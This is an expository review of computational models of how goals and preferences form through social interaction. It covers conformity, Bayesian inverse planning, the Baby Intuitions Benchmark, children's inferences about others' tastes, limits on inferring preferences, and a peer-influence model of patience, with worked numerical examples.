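# Computational models of how goals form through social interaction

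## What it means to get a goal from other people

Computational models of goal formation use equations or programs to describe how a person or machine comes to want something. Those that concern social interaction start from the fact that people want many things because others want, praise or forbid those things. Psychologists, economists and artificial intelligence researchers have all built such models, but they rarely use the same terms for the same things. In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) ask, "Why do we want what we want?" They grant that much of desire is innate. But spice that causes pain in one place makes food worth eating in another, and such variation is hard to explain unless people learn much of what they find rewarding.

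A boy whose mother always gives guests the larger piece of cake might keep it for himself at age four but hand it over at age six. He may have taken on his mother's values, or he may just want to avoid a scolding.

### Goals, preferences, tastes and utility

A *goal* is an outcome that an agent acts to bring about, such as the guest getting the larger piece. A *preference* is how an agent ranks or weights outcomes. An agent can have a preference without a matching goal because, as Freese (2008) points out in *Preferences and the Explanation of Social Behavior*, a person can want neither of two things and still prefer one to the other. A *taste* is the weight an agent gives to a single feature of the outcomes. In Freese's example, a student who takes a scholarship at Northwestern over one at Yale has a preference for Northwestern, while the student's tastes concern the features of the two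 universities that decided the choice.

A *utility function* puts the weights together and gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The boy's might be

U = own cake + w × guest's cake

where w is his taste for the guest's being well fed. Count the larger piece as 3 and the smaller as 1, and let w be 0.5. Keeping the larger piece is then worth 3 + 0.5 = 3.5 and giving it away 1 + 1.5 = 2.5, so he keeps it, by a margin of 1.

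We don't have to believe that the boy actually does this sum. For Freese, a preference is a simplification of whatever goes on inside a person. Saying that someone prefers vanilla to chocolate means that she will choose vanilla unless another preference, a belief or her circumstances get in the way. He doubts that neuroscience will ever find a brain state that neatly matches such a statement.

Researchers use the word "goal" in different ways. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) defines a goal as a ranking of the experiences an agent might have, so a hungry rat's goal is its full ranking of routes through a maze by how likely each is to lead to food. In the terms defined above, that ranking is the rat's preference and reaching the food is its goal.

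### Four reasons why choices converge

At six, the boy makes the same choice as his mother. At least four different changes could have caused this, and the numbers can be set so that each change takes him from preferring to keep the cake by a margin of 1 to preferring to give it away by a margin of 1.

| Reason | What has changed | What would make him keep the cake again |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding disapproval | Keeping the larger piece now brings a scolding, worth −2 | His mother is away and will not find out |
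| Using others' choices as information about the world | From watching his mother he has worked out that well-fed guests bring sweets next time, worth 2 | This guest is about to move abroad |
| A change in his own taste | w has risen from 0.5 to 1.5 | Neither of the above |
| Adopting a joint goal | He and his mother are now hosting together, and a visit that goes well is worth 2 | Somebody else is the host |

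Social psychologists call the pressure to avoid disapproval normative influence. *To Conform or Not to Conform* notes that people under this pressure may change what they do without changing what they think. A norm is a rule of conduct that members of a group follow and expect others to follow. Norms can work in this way, through the threat of sanctions. They can also belong in the taste row, since sociologists hold that people internalise norms and come to feel that following them is right and breaking them is wrong.

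Information from other people can change someone's choices in a way that looks like a change of taste but isn't. *How People Use Social Information to Find out What to Want* (Moutoussis, Dolan and Dayan, 2016) gives the example of someone who used to choose oranges over apples but now chooses apples, having learned from others that oranges don't sell, while their taste in fruit stays the same. Moutoussis et al. reserve "taste" for the function that maps a thing's attributes directly to utility, and they look for cases where that function itself changes even though nobody gains anything by conforming.

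Joint goals belong to the study of cooperation. *Computational foundations of human social intelligence* (Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) describes people collaborating to accomplish what none of them could do alone. When two people carrying a sofa both turn left at the landing, neither has acquired a preference for turning left. Each turns in order to move the sofa, which also depends on what the other person does.

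The list is not complete, since driving on the same side of the road as everyone else fits none of the four very well. Manski (2000), in *Economic Analysis of Social Interactions*, classifies it under "preference interactions" because a driver's ranking of left and right depends on what other drivers do. But the driver's tastes, in the strict sense, have not changed here either, because the driver wanted to arrive safely all along.

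### Why choices alone may not tell the reasons apart

In all four rows of the table, giving beats keeping by the same margin, so any rule of choice that depends only on that margin will produce the same behaviour. Watching the boy hand over more slices of cake will therefore not help an observer tell the rows apart. Changing the circumstances as in the right-hand column does help, though even that can mislead, for instance if the boy suspects that his mother will hear about it later. *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams* gives another example of the problem, in which a medical assistant who follows a senior physician's advice may be deferring to expertise or to power.

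Data on whole populations make matters worse, because they add the possibility that nobody influenced anybody. Manski separates three explanations for the fact that members of a group tend to behave alike. People may respond to what the others do; they may respond to who the others are; or they may simply share a background or an institution, as pupils share teachers. He showed that in a standard linear model the first two are indistinguishable. Let a pupil's marks y depend on the school's average marks, on the average family income in the school, and on the pupil's own family income x:

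y = a + b × (average y) + c × (average x) + d × x

Average both sides over the school, solve for the average of y, and put the result back in:

y = a/(1 − b) + [(c + bd)/(1 − b)] × (average x) + d × x

A researcher can estimate the bracket but not b and c separately. If d = 1, the bracket equals 1 both when b = 0.5 and c = 0 and when b = 0 and c = 1. Pupils respond to one another's marks only in the first case, but the data look the same in both. Manski advised running controlled experiments and asking people how they perceive their interactions.

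In *Distinct neurocomputational mechanisms support informational and socially normative conformity*, Mahmoodi, Nili and colleagues (2022) had 60 participants estimate where a dot had appeared on a screen, rate their confidence, and then see a partner's estimate. On half of the trials the participant could then revise their estimate, and on the other half they watched the partner revise. Two of the four partners were presented as human and two as computers, but all four were simulated. In both the human pair and the computer pair, one partner moved a long way towards the participant's estimates and the other hardly moved.

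Participants yielded more when they were less confident, whether they thought their partner was a human or a computer, as they would if they were using the partner's answers as information. They also yielded more to a partner who had just yielded to them, but only if they believed the partner was human. The coefficient was 0.17 with humans (95% interval 0.05 to 0.28) and 0.01 with computers (−0.1 to 0.14). An experimenter can therefore separate the two motives by varying them independently. But returning a favour is only one form of social pressure, and because the dot had a true position, the experiment could not detect a change of taste. Mahmoodi and colleagues do discuss taste when they question earlier brain-imaging studies, in which people shifted their ratings of attractive faces towards other people's. These shifts were commonly attributed to pressure to conform, but the participants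 may have been unsure what they liked and used the other ratings as a clue.

*Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) ends more hopefully, claiming that an observer can infer the values behind a choice from the choice itself and soundly measure the remaining uncertainty. The two positions are compatible because any such inference starts from a list of utility functions the person might have. If none of the functions listed for the boy has a term for scoldings, the estimate of w will include their whole effect, and he will look kinder than he is.

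### Learning about people and learning from them

*Learning about* other people means inferring their preferences, while *learning from* them, in the sense relevant to how goals form, means changing one's own preferences in response. The term "social learning" does not distinguish between the two. *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (2026), for example, defines it as acquiring information through others, which includes finding out where the good restaurants are and what one's friends like to eat.

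Most models of learning about people are Bayesian. A Bayesian learner starts with a *prior*, the probability it gives each hypothesis before seeing the data. It multiplies each prior probability by the probability of the data under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to sum to one. These rescaled values are the *posterior*, its probabilities after seeing the data.

Suppose a visitor to a village learns that five villagers out of five prefer tea to coffee. What should she expect of a sixth? Let θ be the share of tea drinkers in the village, and let her prior be uniform, so that every share from 0 to 1 is equally plausible to begin with. If the share is θ, the probability of meeting five tea drinkers in a row is θ⁵. Her posterior density is then 6θ⁵, where the 6 makes the total come to one. Averaging θ over that posterior gives her prediction for the sixth villager:

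∫ θ × 6θ⁵ dθ = 6/7, with θ running from 0 to 1

Before she met anyone, her prediction was 1/2. If the sixth villager prefers coffee, her prediction for the seventh drops to 6/8.

Now take a visitor who treats each villager separately, starting with an even chance that the person prefers tea or coffee. He knows as much as she does about the first five villagers, but his estimate for the sixth is still 1/2. She uses a *hierarchical Bayesian model*, in which each individual's preference comes from a group distribution. She infers that distribution too, so what she learns about one villager informs her predictions about the rest. This helps when there is little evidence. *Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017) uses this kind of model to explain how children could get from a few noisy examples of adults' moral decisions to principles that cover people they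 have never met. The inference is only as good as the assumption that the people observed are a fair sample of the group. If the five tea drinkers were all from one family, an estimate of 6/7 for the sixth villager would be too confident.

The visitor may be right about what the whole village likes and still drink coffee. Learning *from* the villagers requires something more, and the models differ over what that is. One possibility is that she isn't sure whether she likes tea but thinks she is the same sort of person as the villagers, which makes 6/7 a reasonable prior probability that she likes it too. Moutoussis and colleagues formalise this idea as an inference about the learner's own taste, and they measured shifts of that sort in several hundred young people. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues instead propose that the learner works out what others value and adopts those values because she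 cares about the people who hold them: "We value the values of those we value." She need not have been in any doubt about her own values beforehand.

Other people can also shape a learner's behaviour through praise and blame, without the learner forming any picture of their preferences. The usual model for this is *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns by trial and error. At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. It picks actions using a rule called its policy, and it learns by adjusting the policy to increase the expected sum of future rewards. Later rewards usually count for less, so the sum is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner add a caregiver's approval by setting utility equal to the reward from the environment plus a social reward. In their simulations, an ordinary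 reinforcement learner soon did what the caregiver rewarded, but stopped once the caregiver had gone. It had acquired a behaviour that brought reward, much like a boy who shares cake only when his mother is watching. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner take it as obvious that human learners are not generally like this.

### Utility functions that come from outside the model

Reinforcement learning can produce subgoals. In an example from Amir and colleagues, the designer of a chess program may set the reward at 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. With practice, the program learns to steer towards positions from which it tends to win, and those positions serve as subgoals. But the designer supplied the goal of winning, and practice does not change it, because learning changes the program's policy but not its reward function.

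Economists have also mostly used a utility function that the modeller writes down at the start, and they have had reasons to do so. Freese notes that models are much less able to give unique, precise predictions once preferences can shift with the events under study. A modeller who can change people's tastes at will can also fit any choice after the fact. The best-known defence of fixed tastes is by George Stigler and Gary Becker, who wrote in 1977 that "tastes neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people".

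Their working position, as Freese explains it, was milder than that. A listener who moves from the "Blue Danube" to the "Well-Tempered Clavier" keeps the same abstract taste for musical appreciation, but experience has made her better at getting it from Bach. One could likewise say that the boy always had a taste for good company, and that two years of visits have taught him to find it in a guest's pleasure. This is a consistent way to describe the change, but the taste for good company has now taken the place of w, and nothing in the model explains where that taste comes from.

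In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) criticize rational-choice theories in general for needing tastes or payoffs to be supplied from outside. They argue that small changes in those numbers may change the results dramatically, and that the modeller seldom has firm grounds for choosing them. They want preferences to be endogenous, which *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) explains as having causes inside the model. Their own theory does not use utility. In their theory, people act by completing patterns, as a large language model does, and in effect answer the question "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as ..."

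Leibo and colleagues claim that their theory explains what rational-choice theories explain, and more simply. The simplicity is open to doubt, since their simulated people are language models already trained on an enormous amount of human culture. They acknowledge that the theory explains less about how individuals develop before they acquire a culture. It begins with a competent adult, and a four-year-old is still developing into one.

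## Inferring what someone wants from what they do

The boy with the cake has to form some idea of what his mother values before he can come to value it too, unless he learns from praise and scolding alone. He can't see her utility function, so he has to infer it from what she does, such as handing a guest the larger piece.

*Inverse planning* is the usual model of how people infer what someone wants from what she does. An observer assumes that the other person chooses roughly rationally, and looks for the goals that would have made her actions likely. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (Chen, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who walks past a Korean and a Lebanese food truck to reach a Mexican one. An observer will conclude that she knew the Mexican truck was there and prefers its food, since otherwise the extra walk would be wasted. *Bayesian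 Theory of Mind* (Baker, 2012) developed the approach for beliefs and desires as well as goals, and tested it by having people judge figures that moved around simple two-dimensional scenes.

### From one choice to a posterior

Suppose the visitor to the tea-drinking village watches one man choose between tea and coffee. Her inference takes four steps.

1. She lists the candidates. Either he prefers tea by 1 unit of utility or he prefers coffee by 1 unit. She has no idea which, so each gets a prior of 0.5.
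2. She needs a rule that turns preferences into choices. Most models use the *softmax choice rule*, in which the probability of option a is exp(βU(a)) divided by the sum of exp(βU) over all the options. The consistency parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 he picks at random, and as β grows he almost never picks the worse one.
3. He takes tea, and she works out the likelihood of that under each candidate. With β = 2, a man who prefers tea by 1 unit takes it with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²) = 0.88. A man who prefers coffee takes tea with probability 0.12.
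4. She multiplies each prior by its likelihood and rescales. The posterior that he prefers tea is (0.5 × 0.88)/(0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.12) = 0.88.

If he takes tea again the next day, the posterior rises to 0.88²/(0.88² + 0.12²) = 0.98. A visitor who initially expected only one villager in ten to prefer tea would have a posterior of 0.45 after one cup and 0.86 after two.

The rule multiplies the utilities by β, so a man whose utilities differ by 2 and whose β is 1 behaves exactly like a man whose utilities differ by 1 and whose β is 2. An observer therefore can't tell whether a man has a strong preference or just chooses carefully, no matter how many cups the observer sees him choose.

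People seem to reason in roughly this way. In *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017) gave 85 students cards showing choices that somebody had made. Of these students, 43 saw 47 choices between bags of sweets and ordered them by how strongly each suggested a liking for sweet X. Choosing X alone over four other single sweets is strong evidence. Choosing a bag that contains X and three other sweets over a bag with only one sweet is weak evidence, because almost anyone would do that. The model's ordering had a rank correlation of 0.98 with these students' average ordering. The other 42 students saw choices between sets of electric shocks and ordered them by how strongly each suggested a tolerance for shock X. For this group, two versions of the model had correlations of 0.90 and 0.93.

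When Jern and colleagues left out the rescaling in step 4 and ranked the choices only by how likely a lover of X would be to make them, the correlation fell to −0.51. Such a person is less likely to choose X when there are more alternatives, so choosing X over two rivals ranks as weaker evidence than choosing it over one. In a further experiment, participants did not expect the people they were judging to be perfect maximisers, which supports using a finite β.

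### The Baby Intuitions Benchmark

Most actions come in sequences, so an observer also has to consider where each step leads. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022) presents a simple model that does this. The benchmark tests whether computer models share the expectations about other agents that developmental psychologists have found in infants. Each episode has eight short scenes in which an agent moves around a grid towards objects, followed by a ninth that either fits the earlier ones or doesn't. Episodes come in pairs with different endings, and a model scores when it rates the plausible ending above the implausible one, so guessing earns 50%.

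The model has two unknowns for each agent. One is θ, the probabilities with which the agent makes each object its goal. Its prior is flat, so every set of probabilities is equally likely before the first scene. The other is β, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the agent's efficiency. Its prior mildly favours efficient over random movement. In each scene the agent draws a goal from θ, after excluding any object it can't reach, and then moves according to the softmax rule. Each move carries a penalty of 1, or √2 if it is diagonal, and the utility of a move is minus the total penalty for reaching the goal by starting with that move.

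In a corridor where the agent can only go forward or back, a step back wastes 2 units, one to take it and one to undo it. An agent with β = 0.8 steps forward with probability 0.83, and an agent with β = 0.2 does so with probability 0.60. The more efficient agent, with β = 0.8, is therefore about 27 times as likely to take ten forward steps in a row.

The program can infer θ just by counting the agent's choices. If there are two objects and the agent has gone to the blue one in all eight scenes, the probability that it will choose blue again is (8 + 1)/(8 + 2) = 0.9. The same formula gave the visitor 6/7 for her sixth villager. To infer β, the program tries five values between 0.2 and 0.8 and computes the probability of the observed moves under each.

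The visitor's model was hierarchical because it pooled information across villagers. This model pools information across scenes with the same agent and treats different agents as unrelated, so its forecast returns to one half when a new agent appears. That scores well on the benchmark because infants expect different agents to have separate preferences.

The program rates the ninth scene by measuring how far the scene shifts the probabilities for the agent's goal, how far it shifts those for β, and how poorly the model fits the movements overall. It converts each measure into a plausibility between 0 and 1 and multiplies the three, so a large surprise on any one of them makes the scene implausible. For example, if the agent heads for the red object after eight trips to the blue one, the probability that its goal is the red object rises from 0.1 to nearly 1.

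| What the model has to expect | Bayesian model | Best of three neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Agents take efficient routes | 96.0% | 88.8% |
| An agent keeps its preference | 99.7% | 48.3% |
| Different agents have different preferences | 99.2% | 50.3% |
| Agents go for what they can reach | 99.7% | 81.6% |
| Agents take preparatory steps, such as fetching a key | 98.5% | 79.9% |

The gap in the second row is striking, although the networks did slightly better on a few subtasks. The comparison was also not quite even. The Bayesian program read the agents' exact positions from data files, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tuned its plausibility ratings on 220 artificial episodes resembling the test, because the benchmark's own training set contains no implausible endings. The scores measure agreement with the benchmark's answers, not with the reactions of actual infants, so they show that these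 assumptions are sufficient for the task but not that babies make them.

### What children make of other people's choices

*The Child as Econometrician* (Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) provides evidence from children. It compares the results of several experiments with the predictions of a model borrowed from economists, who use it to predict which cars or telephone services people will buy. In the model, each option's utility is the sum of the utilities of its features, choices follow the softmax rule, and the prior over feature utilities is a normal distribution.

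In an experiment by Kushnir, Xu and Wellman, three- and four-year-olds watched a squirrel puppet take five red discs from a box of toys. They were then asked to pick which of three toys Squirrel liked, and did this twice with different toys. On average, they chose the disc 0.96 times out of 2 when the box held only discs, 1.29 times when half of the toys were discs and 1.67 times when 18% were. The same five discs are much better evidence of a preference when discs are rare, because a squirrel with no preference would draw five in a row with probability 1 from the first box, 1/32 from the second and about 1/5,300 from the third. The model's predictions had a mean squared error of 0.008, and its one free parameter made little difference to the fit.

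Children can also tell a strong preference from a frequent choice. Hu and colleagues showed 31 preschoolers a puppet that chose toy A over toy C five times out of five and toy B over toy C seven times out of ten. The puppet had picked B more often, but 86% of the children said it would prefer A, as the model predicts.

A more surprising application is to explain when children discover that tastes differ. Repacholi and Gopnik had an adult show pleasure at raw broccoli and disgust at crackers, then hold out a hand for some food. Broccoli made up 12.5% of the children's offers at 14 months and 69% at 18 months. Lucas and colleagues explain the change as a switch from a simple model, in which everybody has the same preferences, to a more flexible one, in which each person has their own. Bayesian inference penalises flexibility, because a model that could fit almost any data gives a low probability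 to the data actually observed. A child whose family mostly likes what she likes should therefore start with the simpler model and give it up only as disagreements accumulate. Under the simpler model, learning what other people want and learning what to want are the same inference, because anyone's choice is evidence about the tastes that everybody shares.

The account at first predicted that offers of crackers would rise before they fell, but the experiment showed no sign of that. Giving the simpler model a prior of 0.9 brought the predictions closer to the data, though Lucas and colleagues chose that number after seeing the results. A separate experiment by Ma and Xu supports the account better. They found that 16-month-olds were more willing to hand over a boring toy when the adult had picked it from among many exciting ones (44% of cases) than when there had been nothing else to pick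 (9%).

### When the person cares about someone else

The mother's choice of who gets the larger piece depends on a utility function that includes the guest's. Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009), in *Help or Hinder*, extended inverse planning to cases of this kind. Their complex agent has the reward

R = ρ × (the other agent's expected reward) − (the cost of its own action)

where a positive ρ makes it a helper and a negative ρ a hinderer. This is close to the boy's utility function, with ρ in the place of w. To plan, the agent needs a model of what the other one wants, and the observer has to infer both agents' goals together.

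Ullman and colleagues made 24 animations of a large and a small figure in a maze with a flower, a tree and sometimes a boulder. They stopped each animation at four different points, and 20 adults said whether the large figure was trying to reach the flower, reach the tree, help the small figure or hinder it. For comparison with inverse planning, they also fitted a model that used ten visual cues, such as the distance between the figures. Overall, the two models matched the adults' judgments about equally well, with correlations of 0.83 for inverse planning and 0.77 for the cue model, which did slightly better on the flower and the tree. But inverse planning was much better at telling help from hindrance (0.73 against 0.44). Pushing a boulder aside and stepping out of the way can both help the small figure reach its goal, though they look nothing alike. When Ullman and colleagues fitted the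 cue model to scenes without a boulder and then applied it to scenes with one, its correlation fell to 0.42.

The inverse-planning model's judgment differed from people's in one scene, where the large figure nudges the small one towards the flower, which the small one was about to reach anyway, and then wanders off to the tree. People called this helping. In the model, staying put would have taken less effort and been nearly as useful, so the nudge is no evidence of kindness. A related weakness is that the model's helper doesn't assist with a goal that has almost no chance of success, though people often do.

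*Help or Hinder* treats helping as one of four possible goals, while *Inferring Hidden Motives* treats concern for others as a matter of degree. In the second paper's experiments, a chooser picks between two ways of allotting points to themselves and another player. The observer assigns a probability to every combination of weights the chooser might put on their own points and the other player's, and updates these probabilities after each choice using the softmax rule. Fuller versions add separate weights for the chooser's dislike of being behind and of being ahead.

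In one experiment, 83 students predicted the choices of four computer characters. One character valued both players' points equally, and another wanted to beat its partner. A single choice rarely revealed which character was choosing, since an option that gave the chooser 4 more points and the other player 2 more appealed to three of the four. The researchers scored each model by its total negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the model gives higher probability to the predictions people made. The Bayesian model scored 5,811, compared with 13,272 for guessing and 10,684 for a version that never updated its beliefs. The researchers also tried more than 15,000 models in which people sort others into three to six types, and the best of these scored about 8,470. They concede that non-Bayesian models can also combine memory with new evidence.

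In a second experiment, 73 people played with one another, alternating between choosing and predicting. Most put some weight on a stranger's points, but about nine times as much on their own. They disliked being ahead more than being behind. When predicting, they expected others to dislike being behind more, so their priors about the motives of their own group were inaccurate.

In Chen and colleagues' model, the cost of an action depends partly on the relationship between the people involved. If Alice and Bob bite from the same burrito, the cost is the effort involved plus a discomfort that shrinks as their relationship becomes more intimate. Sharing a burrito this way therefore suggests a close relationship, but less so if they were starving or would have had to go to another truck for a knife to cut it. Across six experiments with 1,554 people, the model's predictions correlated with average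 judgments at about 0.99, though averaging over many stories hides a good deal of disagreement. The same method can also infer how much weight someone gives to different considerations in moral decisions, or what goal two people are pursuing together.

### What the calculation costs

An observer in these models has to work out what a person would do under each possible set of preferences, and then weigh the possibilities against one another. The computation needed for both steps grows quickly.

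*Enumeration* evaluates every hypothesis on a list, and its result is exact for that list. It suits small sets, such as five values of β or a 21-by-21 grid of weights (441 points). But the number of points grows exponentially with the number of weights, and seven weights with 21 values each give 1.8 billion combinations.

Optimisation can look for the *single most probable hypothesis* without visiting all the others. This takes much less computation but discards the uncertainty. The visitor would report only that the man prefers tea, whether the probability was 0.88 after one cup or 0.98 after two. *Inferring Hidden Motives* uses optimisation for a different purpose, to estimate what each participant believed at the outset. The search often failed to converge, because multiplying all of a person's weights by a constant could leave the predicted behaviour unchanged. The researchers fixed this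 by adding a small penalty on large weights, which also pulled the estimates slightly towards zero.

*Markov chain Monte Carlo* takes a random walk through the hypotheses. At each step, the program proposes a new hypothesis and compares its posterior probability with that of the current one. If the new hypothesis is more probable, the program moves to it. Otherwise, it moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the new hypothesis's probability to the current one's. In the tea example, the program moves from "prefers tea" to "prefers coffee" with probability 0.12/0.88 and always moves back, so in the long run it spends 88% of its time at "prefers tea". The method can handle many weights at once, and because it uses only ratios, the program doesn't have to rescale the probabilities. But it may need thousands of steps, each of which can require solving a new planning problem, and a new observation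 usually means starting again. Jern and colleagues used plain Monte Carlo simulation, without the walk, and drew 20 million samples to compute their predictions.

*Variational approximation* fits a distribution from a simple family, such as normal curves, as closely as possible to the true posterior. It is usually faster than a random walk, but it can't represent a shape outside the family. If a chooser's gifts could come from generosity or from guilt about being ahead, the posterior may have two peaks, and a single normal curve may fit only one of them and greatly understate the uncertainty.

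*Particle methods* keep a limited sample of weighted hypotheses and reweight them after every action, which suits an observer watching events unfold. The true hypothesis may drop out of the sample or never enter it. In simulations for *Inferring Hidden Motives*, beliefs computed with particles correlated at above 0.993 with those from the full grid, and were typically computed several orders of magnitude faster. *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* reduces computation further by ignoring any hypothesis whose probability is below 0.1.

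None of this helps an observer who doesn't know what else the other person could have done. Chen and colleagues used a language model to list a few alternatives for each story and rate the effort and awkwardness of each, and the Bayesian part of their model then compared them. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) goes further, using a language model to predict what a human partner would do under each candidate goal and to assess how well the partner's behaviour matches. The modeller doesn't have to write out a utility function, but the likelihoods are only as good as the language model's predictions and assessments.

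### Odd preferences or poor reasoning?

All these methods assume that people tend to choose what they prefer. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour can never establish this. They model a person as a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy. They first show that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The planner could simply ignore the reward function and always produce the observed policy.

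The man who keeps choosing tea may like tea and choose sensibly. He may have no preference and choose tea out of habit. Or he may prefer coffee and reliably pick the worse option, which amounts to a β of −2. He would then take tea with probability 0.88, the same as a tea lover with a β of 2. If the visitor gives the two values of β equal priors, her posterior that he likes tea stays at one half however many cups she sees. If she gives −2 a prior of 1%, the posterior rises and levels off at 0.99.

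Changing the circumstances could distinguish the boy's kindness from his fear of a scolding, but it doesn't help here because Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. They also show that someone who tries to act on the person's behalf without any assumptions about the planner can't rule out doing at least half as badly as the worst possible case.

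Preferring the simplest explanation isn't enough to identify what a person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and reward function. Any such program must already be able to generate the person's policy, and a few more lines turn that policy into "he does this whatever he wants" or "he wants to do exactly what he does". These empty explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. Flipping the sign of both the planner and the reward function also adds very little to the program, so simplicity doesn't distinguish what a person wants from its opposite. The sensible explanation is probably more complicated than the empty ones, because it has to specify every human bias and how strong it is. This last claim is the least secure, and they present it as a conjecture supported by qualitative arguments.

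Still, people judge one another's preferences all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about how humans reason, beyond a preference for simple explanations, and they hope that a few such assumptions and enough data will be sufficient to infer preferences. All the models in this section include some assumptions of this kind. For example, the five values of β in the benchmark model are all positive, which excludes agents that systematically avoid what they want.

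How much this matters depends on what the model is for. A psychologist who wants to explain how a child interprets her father's behaviour needs to describe the child's assumptions, and the experiments above suggest that softmax does this fairly well. But softmax has a known flaw as a description of the father himself, because it treats mistakes as random when many are systematic. If he smokes every evening but wishes he didn't, an observer who assumes softmax will conclude that he loves smoking, and will become more certain each evening. Some models infer preferences together with particular biases, such as giving too much weight to the near future, but they can find only the biases their designers included. The father could also say that he wants to stop, but speech is behaviour too, so the child needs another assumption to decide whether to believe what he says or what his smoking suggests.

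## Learning what to want from a peer's choices

A girl can conclude that her father loves smoking without wanting to smoke herself. But if she isn't sure of her own taste, like the village visitor who doesn't know whether she likes tea, it may change as she learns about other people. Moutoussis and colleagues tested their model of this process on patience, and few people could say exactly how patient they are.

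### Putting a number on patience

Someone who would rather have £5 today than £10 in a month treats the later money as worth less than half its face value. In *hyperbolic discounting*, a reward R that arrives after D days has a present value of

V = R/(1 + KD)

where K is the discount rate. With K = 0.0183, £10 in 30 days is worth £6.45 now. The value drops steeply at first and then levels off. Waiting one month takes £3.55 off the £10, but waiting thirteen months instead of twelve takes off only another 9 pence or so.

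Discount rates vary widely between people, so researchers usually work with the logarithm, k = ln K. A higher k means less patience, and the K of 0.0183 above corresponds to k = −4. Among Moutoussis and colleagues' participants, k averaged −4.67 with a standard deviation of 1.82, so a person one standard deviation above the average discounts at about six times the rate of a person at the average.

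The 738 participants were aged 14 to 24 and lived in London and Cambridgeshire. Each made 60 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger one later. They then predicted the choices of a peer, learning after each prediction whether it was right. The peer was a simulation with a first name common in the participant's generation, and its discount rate was either about ten times the participant's own or about a tenth of it. This phase ended when the participant had got eight of the last ten predictions right, or after 60 trials. Finally, participants chose for themselves again, in blocks of ten that alternated with blocks of predictions. The researchers paid out one of each participant's own choices for real, at the chosen delay. They paid nothing for agreeing with the peer or for predicting the peer correctly.

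### Why inconsistent choices may be a sign of uncertainty

Most people choose inconsistently in a task like this. A participant might wait for £10 on one trial and turn down a slightly better offer a few minutes later. Under the softmax rule, her taste is fixed and she makes errors when comparing the two values. In Moutoussis and colleagues' model, her taste varies instead. For each choice, she draws k from a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation u, then takes whichever option is better at that value. The spread u is her *preference uncertainty*.

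Suppose she can have £5 today or £10 in 30 days. She values the two equally when k = ln(1/30) = −3.40, and she waits whenever her draw is below that. If m is −4, she waits 73% of the time when u is 1 and 98% of the time when u is 0.3.

The two accounts make different predictions when the stakes change. Multiplying both sums by ten raises the difference between their values from £1.45 to £14.50, so under softmax her choices become much more consistent. Under the alternative, her consistency does not change, because the cut-off depends only on the delay and the ratio of the two sums.

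The preference-uncertainty and softmax models both have two free parameters. The preference-uncertainty model fitted 64% of participants better, but the advantage was small. It made a typical person's 60 choices about 1.6 times as probable as softmax did. With softmax, impatient people appeared to be much noisier choosers than patient ones (a correlation of 0.55), though there is no obvious reason why someone who dislikes waiting should also be careless. With the preference-uncertainty model, the correlation was −0.03.

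Someone whose taste varies, wanting tea on some days and coffee on others, may still be sure of it. Moutoussis and colleagues also accept that an unsure person could act on her best estimate of her taste every time, in which case her choices would reveal no uncertainty. Forty of their participants always took the sooner sum or always the larger one. The model assigns them almost no uncertainty, though they may never have seen an offer that tempted them the other way.

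### Averaging one's own taste with a peer's

The learner in the model assumes that she and the peer belong to the same *reference group*. Their true tastes are each drawn from a normal distribution with variance σᵣ², and she has no information about its mean. The difference between two such draws has variance 2σᵣ², so if she knew the peer's taste exactly, she could use it to estimate her own with that variance. But she has only seen some of his choices, which adds a variance of σₒ². Her evidence about herself has variance σₛ².

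To combine two estimates of the same thing, a Bayesian weights each by its *precision*, which is 1 divided by its variance:

new k = [kₛ/σₛ² + kₒ/(σₒ² + 2σᵣ²)] / [1/σₛ² + 1/(σₒ² + 2σᵣ²)]

For example, suppose a learner with k = −4 and a variance of 1 watches a less patient peer with k = −2 and a variance of 0.25. The reference group has a variance of 0.5. The peer's precision is 1/(0.25 + 1) = 0.8 and the learner's is 1, so the learner's new k is (−4 − 1.6)/1.8 = −3.11. If the learner's variance had been only 0.09, her precision would have been 11.1 and her new k would have been −3.87.

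| | Unsure learner (variance 1) | Surer learner (variance 0.09) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the peer's taste | 0.44 | 0.07 |
| k before and after | −4 and −3.11 | −4 and −3.87 |
| Present value of £10 in 30 days | £6.45, then £4.28 | £6.45, then £6.14 |
| Chance of waiting for £10 over £5 today | 73%, then 35% | 98%, then 95% |

The peer values the £10 at £1.98. Both learners start with the same average taste and see the same choices, but afterwards the unsure one usually takes the £5 and the surer one almost never does.

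### How far the participants moved

The great majority of participants moved towards the peer without overtaking him. Moutoussis and colleagues plot each person's shift, and their average parameter values give a rough idea of its size. With u at about 1.2 and σᵣ at 1.13, the formula predicts that a person will move about a third of the way towards a peer whose taste she knows exactly. For an average participant with an impatient peer, that would lower the present value of £10 in 30 days from about £7.80 to £6.15. This estimate is calculated from averages, not measured, and it probably overstates the shift because real learners don't know the peer's taste exactly.

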